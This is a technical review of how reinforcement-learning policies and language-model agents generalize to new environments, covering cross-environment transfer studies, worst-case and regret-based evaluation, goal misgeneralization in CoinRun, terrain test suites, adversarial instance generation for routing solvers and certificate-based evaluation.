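Language-model agents can face a larger change than new cities or distances, because a new environment may bring different goals, observations and actions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) separated this change from a change in difficulty. They trained the open-weight models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, which scores each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task.

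They used five text environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid. WebShop and BabyAI give graded rewards, while the other three reward only complete success.

For the test across difficulty levels, Xi and colleagues labelled tasks easy or hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. The table gives the 7B model's average scores on hard test tasks. The last column is the gain from training on easy tasks divided by the gain from training on hard ones.

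| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |

In three of the environments, training on easy tasks gave nearly all the benefit of training on hard ones. Much of what the agent learned was probably how the environment works, such as which commands it accepts, and this is the same for easy and hard tasks. Knowing how to use a search engine helps less with a hard question, which may explain why training on easy tasks gave a smaller share of the benefit in SearchQA. Training on easy tasks before hard ones often gave the best results, but for the 7B model on WebShop it scored 83.0 over all tasks, compared with 86.5 for a random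 mixture.

### The same agents in new environments

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments where it had not trained. The table shows how many points the 7B model's score changed from before training. Each row is a training environment and each column a test environment.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
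| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Fifteen of the table's 20 transfers to a new environment show gains, but many are small. Each score averages eight attempts per task, which reduces the effect of chance within episodes but not between training runs, so changes of one or two points may be luck.

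Training on other environments helps most on BabyAI. The average gain on BabyAI from training on the other four environments is about half the gain from training on BabyAI itself, while for the other environments this share is below 10%. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge. ALFWorld and SearchQA require actions in a strict format and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so the agent can't tell what was wrong.

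The largest loss came from training on BabyAI and testing on WebShop, which lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The two models may have learned different behaviours, or one of the training runs may have been unusual.

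The environments' scoring rules also affect the averages. An agent that always buys a product meeting three of four requirements could score 75 under a graded rule and 0 under a rule that counts only complete success. An average change over WebShop, SearchQA and ALFWorld therefore combines partial credit with success rates. The turn limit matters too. All tests allowed 20 turns, but training had allowed 5 in SearchQA and 30 in ALFWorld.

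### When scores elsewhere fall

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as the score in the training environment rose, so the team looked for training environments that limit this loss.

Liu and colleagues used four environments. Two of them, WebShop and ALFWorld, also appear in Xi and colleagues' study. The others are Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Each training run lasted 150 steps. Liu and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last four saved checkpoints and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

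They rated each environment by how much information the agent receives in each state and by how much planning its tasks require. The last column shows how well agents trained in that environment performed in other environments.

| Training environment | Information in each state | Planning complexity | Performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | High (3,114) | High (44.0) | High |
| SciWorld | Medium (2,851) | High (43.5) | High |
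| WebShop | High (3,063) | Low (33.9) | Medium |
| ALFWorld | Low (1,572) | Medium (42.0) | Low |

The two properties together fit the ranking, but neither does alone. Agents trained on WebShop did worse in other environments than agents trained on SciWorld, even though WebShop gives more information. ALFWorld was the worst training environment of the four, even though it requires more planning than WebShop. With only four environments, other pairs of properties might fit the ranking just as well.

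Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of transfer. Training on Sokoban's abstract grid led to better results on SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms.

Liu and colleagues tested one of the two properties by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training. Performance in other environments consistently improved. This is much stronger evidence than the ranking because only the observations changed. It supports the role of information but not that of planning, and it does not show whether the agent benefits from the quantity of text or from learning to ignore distractions.

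Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even though it did not always improve the score in the training environment. A researcher who checked only that score might therefore turn the reasoning off to save computing time.

The starting models had already been trained on some of the test environments, so these were not strictly unseen. The original Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues first gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. They trained a second starting model on expert demonstrations from SciWorld mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. When a starting model is then trained on Sokoban and tested on WebShop, a drop in its score is partly due to forgetting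 this earlier training.

This preparation protected some skills at the expense of others. Scores in the environments it covered stayed stable during later reinforcement learning, while scores in environments it left out fell sharply. An evaluation limited to the covered environments would have made the training look harmless.

The different starting points may also explain why Xi and colleagues found small average gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. Xi and colleagues began with models that had not been specially prepared for these environments, and almost any practice at acting in a text environment might help such models. A model that has already practised has less to learn from further training and has more existing skill that it could forget. However, the studies also used different models and environments, so this explanation needs a direct test.

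### Different shifts, different rivals

The routing studies change the size, layout or distances of instances but keep the task the same. The closest equivalent for language-model agents is a change of difficulty within one environment. Transfer works best in these cases, provided that what the policy learned still applies. For example, the same formula gives the saving from a 2-opt move for 100 cities and for 2,000, and WebShop accepts the same commands for easy and hard purchases.

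Moving an agent from BabyAI to WebShop is more like using a policy trained to build tours to schedule jobs in a factory. Most optimisation networks could not process the new input. A language model can attempt any task described in text, so researchers can test much larger shifts with it, but its pretraining may have included similar tasks, which makes it harder to tell how new the environment is. The shift in the MetaBox-v2 study is intermediate, since its optimisers faced new families of functions but could still take the same kinds of action.

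The two fields also use different baselines to judge transfer. Routing policies are compared with classical solvers that need no training, so a policy can transfer well and still not be worth using. Agents are compared with the same model before the extra training, so a negative result means that training made the model worse at the new task. Poor transfer also has different consequences, because a company can run a learned and a classical solver on the same deliveries and drive the shorter route, while someone whose agent has bought the wrong product usually can't go back and let the original model try.

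## Finding the worst cases and the causes of failure

Someone whose robot falls or whose agent buys the wrong product needs to know how badly a policy can fail and on which instances, but an average shows neither. The interquartile mean can leave out all the failures, and a performance profile shows how common they are but not what causes them.

### Three stricter measures

Suppose two policies attempt the same five levels many times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeed. Level 5 is impossible because a wall seals off the goal.

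| Level | Best possible | Policy A | Policy B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A has the higher average, 64% against 61%. A stricter test is to score each policy by its *worst instance*. Both policies then score 0 because level 5 is impossible. Any other policy would also score 0, so a single impossible level makes the measure useless for comparing policies.

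The *mean of the worst fraction*, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the lowest scores. Over the worst 40% of levels, A averages 15% and B averages 35%. The impossible level lowers both averages, but the difference between them is still visible.

*Regret* is the loss against the best achievable result on the same instance:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,c)=G(\pi_c^*,c)-G(\pi,c),$$

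where π*_c is again the best policy for context c. The largest regret is 70 points for A and 30 for B. Level 5 adds nothing to either, because no policy could have done better there. For a tour, regret is its length minus the optimal length, so it has the same problem of scale as any other cost, and researchers have to normalise it before comparing instances.

The worst result also depends on how many instances researchers test. If a policy fails on 1% of levels, a test with 100 levels has a 63% chance of including at least one that it fails, and a test with 1,000 almost certainly includes one. The same policy's worst result therefore tends to be worse in a larger test. The mean of the worst 5% of results depends much less on the size of the test.

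### The worst levels out of 10,000

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) test navigation policies by their mean success rate on the worst fraction of levels. They generate 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable and run the policy ten times on each. They then rerun it on the levels with the lowest success rates and report only the results from these reruns.

The second set is necessary because choosing the worst levels from the first selects for bad luck, just as choosing the best checkpoint selects for good luck. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time on every level, the worst 1% of the 10,000 levels would still show a success rate of about 58% after ten attempts each. When levels differ in difficulty, the score from the second set is probably a little too high, because some of the selected levels were merely unlucky and some of the hardest were not selected.

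In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal using only distance readings, its own speed and the direction to the goal. All the training methods had similar average success rates, but Rutherford and colleagues' method did better on the worst levels. Their method favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. It picks levels with high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. On grid mazes, most methods also performed similarly on a set of hand-designed levels but differed on the worst random ones.

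This procedure needs a way to exclude impossible levels. In a maze, a program can do this by searching for a path to the goal, but there may be no such check for a walking robot or a language-model agent.

### When the best possible result is unknown

Searching for hard instances can produce impossible ones. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a program to design practice mazes for an agent. When they rewarded the program for lowering the agent's return, it built mazes with unreachable goals, from which the agent can learn nothing.

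Their alternative rewards the program for regret, estimated as a second agent's best return over several attempts minus the first agent's average return. In an impossible maze both agents get 0, so the program gains nothing. It gains most from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. On an unseen maze called Labyrinth, agents trained this way succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-lowering program and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. However, the estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If neither agent can solve a difficult but possible maze, the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze.

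*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes an estimate of regret that is easier to compute. It replaces the optimum with the highest return the agent has earned on the level so far, then subtracts the return that the agent's network currently predicts. Suppose solving a level earns a return of 1. On a solvable level that the agent has never solved, the highest return is 0 and the prediction is probably near 0, so the estimated regret is about 0 when the true regret is 1. On a level that the agent always solves, a prediction of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.2. The estimate therefore wrongly indicates more room for improvement on the level the agent has mastered.

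Rutherford and colleagues found this kind of error in practice. They compared two common estimates with the robot's success rates on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. The estimate based on the highest return rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with p(1 − p). They suspect the estimates were poor because the robot could observe so little of each level.

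They also trained agents using the actual failure rate on solvable levels, which is close to true regret. These agents did about as well as those trained with their own method. When they applied the same score to all levels, including impossible ones, the agents did poorly because the score favoured the impossible levels. Regret is therefore a sound target when the best result is known, but a reported regret means little unless the researchers explain how they estimated that result.

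### Moving the coin

Changing one factor at a time can explain why a policy fails on an instance, which a low score alone doesn't. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

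An ordinary test, with the coin in its usual place, would probably not have revealed this. Langosco and colleagues describe the agents as competent in that setting, but do not give a separate score for new levels. However, Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms, given enough training levels and time, learn a near-optimal policy for all its ordinary levels.

The score with moved coins is also easy to misread as partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moves or jumps to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie in its path. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding obstacles rather than seeking the coin.

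Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than they would have missed invisible ones, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the policy still acts skilfully on new instances, but its behaviour fits a different objective from the one in training. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures earn a return of 0 in CoinRun, so readers can't tell them apart from the score. The remedies differ, because more practice at jumping would not help an agent that jumps well and ignores the coin.

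Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or simply to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut than the part that chooses actions, even though both had the same training.

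In a maze game, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong, because the training levels left open whether colour or shape mattered.

The hundred thousand CoinRun training levels varied the obstacles widely but not the coin's position, and a little variation in position helped greatly. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze with cheese as the goal, where agents trained with the cheese in a region around one corner kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

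### One obstacle at a time

The coin test depended on someone suspecting that the coin's position mattered. A test suite can make such checks routine by isolating each known difficulty. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses generated ground. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) tests policies on terrains that each have only stumps, pits, stairs or rough ground. *TRACED* (2025) uses the same four classes, with pits 5 units wide, stumps 2 units high, five steps and fixed roughness. It adds a gentle standard terrain and a "hardcore" one that combines obstacles.

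Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on 128 terrains of each class. They trained all the policies with PPO but varied how the training terrains were chosen. One method picks terrains at random, ACCEL gradually edits terrains with a high estimated regret, and PATH, Liu and Chen's own method, moves to harder terrain once the agent has mastered easier terrain. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

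| Terrain | Random choice | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 265 | 313 | 322 |
| Hardcore | 32 | 184 | 241 |
| Rough ground | 67 | 231 | 267 |
| Pits | 22 | 39 | 230 |
| Stairs | 38 | 54 | 178 |
| Stumps | −20 | 93 | 239 |
| Mean | 67 | 152 | 246 |

ACCEL's mean of 152 is more than twice that of random choice, but on pits ACCEL does hardly better than random choice. The mean alone would not have shown someone trying to improve ACCEL that pits and stairs are the place to start.

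These terrains are "held out" only in a limited sense. The training generator can produce pits up to 10 units wide and stumps up to 5 units high, so every class of test terrain lies within its range. The suite tests unusual combinations, such as wide pits on otherwise easy ground, but not obstacles larger than any in training.

Liu and Chen also drew 1,000 terrains at random from the full range. PATH solved 11% of them and the other methods 1% to 4%. Many of these terrains are extremely difficult and some may be impossible, so nobody knows whether 11% is close to the best possible result. Measuring regret would settle this, but we can't calculate it without the highest possible return on each terrain. *TRACED* gives the maximum as 300. In Liu and Chen's version, PATH averages 322 on gentle ground, so its regret against that maximum would be −22.

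The reverse happened with mazes. ACCEL's policies solved 97.6% of 1,000 random mazes. They averaged 84% on ten hand-designed layouts, and only 28% on one with sixteen rooms and few doors. Their interquartile mean over the ten layouts was still nearly perfect.

### Searching for hard deliveries

Hand-made test suites contain only the difficulties that someone thought of, but a program can search for instances on which a given policy does badly. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for solvers trained by reinforcement learning. The solvers handle problems with several objectives, including planning tours, routing deliveries and packing a knapsack.

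A problem with two objectives, such as total distance and the length of the longest route, usually has no single best solution. The solver receives a preference, for example 70% weight on one objective and 30% on the other, and finds a solution for it. Repeating this for many preferences gives a set of compromises. The *hypervolume* measures the quality of the whole set, and larger is better. It is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of all results that are worse than at least one of the solutions, up to a fixed limit. The reported gap is the percentage by which a solver's hypervolume falls short of a classical method's.

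The generator starts from a random instance x and a preference. The solver samples tours, and the program calculates

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(\pi\mid x)}{b(x)}\,\log p(\pi\mid x).$$

Here π is a tour, L is its cost under the preference, b is the average cost of the sampled tours, and p is the probability that the solver produces the tour. The program repeats the following step three times. It moves the cities slightly in the direction that increases ℓ, which gives the most weight to making costly tours more probable, and then rescales the coordinates to the allowed range. With 101 preferences and 100 starting instances for each, this produces 10,100 hard instances.

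The table shows the gaps of two solvers on delivery routing with two objectives and 100 stops.

| Solver | Ordinary instances | Generated hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| CNH | 0.62% | 3.99% |
| EMNH | 4.11% | 4.32% |

The search exposed a weakness in CNH, whose gap grew more than sixfold. Liu and colleagues also cite EMNH's gap of 4.32% as a sign of a strong attack, but that gap was almost as large on ordinary instances.

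CNH fell further behind the classical method on the hard instances, even though its raw hypervolume rose from 0.239 on ordinary instances to 0.260 on the hard ones. The classical method's rose more, from 0.241 to 0.271. CNH's raw hypervolume alone would have suggested an improvement, so, as with regret, finding the failure requires a comparison with what was achievable on the same instances.

Liu and colleagues then trained the solvers further on a mixture of ordinary and hard instances and tested them on clustered delivery stops from a different generator. With 100 stops, CNH's gap went from 1.67% to −2.01%, so it now beat the classical method. On two-objective tours of 200 evenly scattered cities, the gap shrank from 2.21% to 1.54%. The retrained solvers also had more training than the originals, which may explain part of the gain.

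### Do the hard cases occur in use?

Training on the generated instances also improved the solvers' results on clustered stops, which suggests that these instances are relevant to other problems. But the clustered stops are artificial too, and Liu and colleagues did not compare their hard instances with real deliveries, so it remains unclear whether their generator produces instances that resemble real ones.

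The instances a search finds may be unrealistic, because the program can move each stop independently, while real addresses lie along streets and in towns. The program also has no information about how likely an instance is, so it can show that a policy fails but not how often. A random sample of 10,000 levels shows roughly how often a policy fails on the generator's output. A longer search may also find a worse failure, so the result depends partly on how much searching was done.

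A company could check how realistic the hard instances are by describing each one with a few features, such as how tightly the stops cluster, and counting how many of its past delivery rounds have similar values. It could also test whether the solver that does best on the generated cases does best on the worst 5% of past rounds. If it doesn't, the generated cases are a poor guide for choosing a solver, though they may still be useful for training. Failures are easier to judge when people can describe them. An engineer can say whether a robot will meet pits of a certain width, but a list of 100 shifted coordinates is hard to interpret.

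### A function that tracks progress

All the methods so far score whole episodes. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) try to identify the steps at which a policy goes wrong. Their tasks require an agent to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, such as a collision. The tasks form an ordered family, each shifting the start, the goal or both by a fixed amount.

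They train a network C(s, i), which gives a number for state s in task i. The network learns from example trajectories that a planner produces for the first few tasks. To be a *certificate of correct generalisation*, the function has to meet four conditions:

1. It is zero or higher at every safe state in the demonstrations.
2. Within a task, it falls by more than a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
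3. Its value at the goal of one task is higher than its value at the start of the next. (The printed formula compares two goals, but the explanation and the training procedure use the next start.)
4. It is negative at every unsafe state.

The value works like a countdown. If it starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the agent must reach the goal within 20 steps. The agent can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because the value there would be negative. This is essentially the proof of the paper's theorem that if such a function exists for a set of demonstrations, all of them reach their goals safely.

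To evaluate a new policy, Subramanian and colleagues run it on later tasks in the family and count the states that break a condition. They take a lower percentage of violations to mean that the policy generalises better.

The paper tests ten algorithms, including PPO and several designed for transfer, on a simulated car and two kinds of robotic arm. The car policies were trained on five tasks and tested on 15 new ones, while the arm policies were trained on four and tested on six. In all the experiments, policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. The paper calls this correlation strong but gives no coefficient. Obstacles made the tasks much harder, and some runs had violations at over 90% of states.

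Part of this correlation comes from how violations are counted. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so a car that crashes at step 6 of 30 has at least 80% violations, whatever the network's values are. A more informative test would leave out those steps, or check whether the certificate predicts success better than the distance left to the goal does. The experiments also counted violations and successes on the same new tasks, so they don't show that the certificate reduces the number of tests needed. The certificate's distinctive benefit would be to identify the faulty steps, but the experiments didn't test whether the flagged steps caused the failures.

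### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to the demonstrations and does not guarantee anything about a new policy. The countdown argument would also apply to a new trajectory without violations if the function were negative at every unsafe state. But training penalises errors only at the states it samples, so the network may be wrong elsewhere.

The network needs examples of unsafe states, so the planner supplies collisions as well as successes. But the theorem implies that no function can meet all four conditions on a set that includes a collision. Training therefore enforces the steady fall only between safe states, so the finished network is not a certificate for all of its training data.

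The network itself has to generalise as well. Suppose the value falls by 1 per step and each task takes two steps:

| | Start | Midway | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Task 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the pattern continues, a perfect run of task 3 ends with a violation. Smaller falls in later tasks would prevent this, and the definition allows them. But the car network was trained on tasks 0 to 4 and then had to extrapolate sensible values for task numbers 5 to 19.

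The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the agent can't leave an unsafe state, and that the unsafe states are the same in every task. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good, representative demonstrations may be unavailable for complex or poorly understood tasks. The need for an ordered family is also restrictive. CoinRun's levels, for example, have a goal and unsafe states, as the method requires, but they don't form such a family because they come from random seeds and their obstacles differ.
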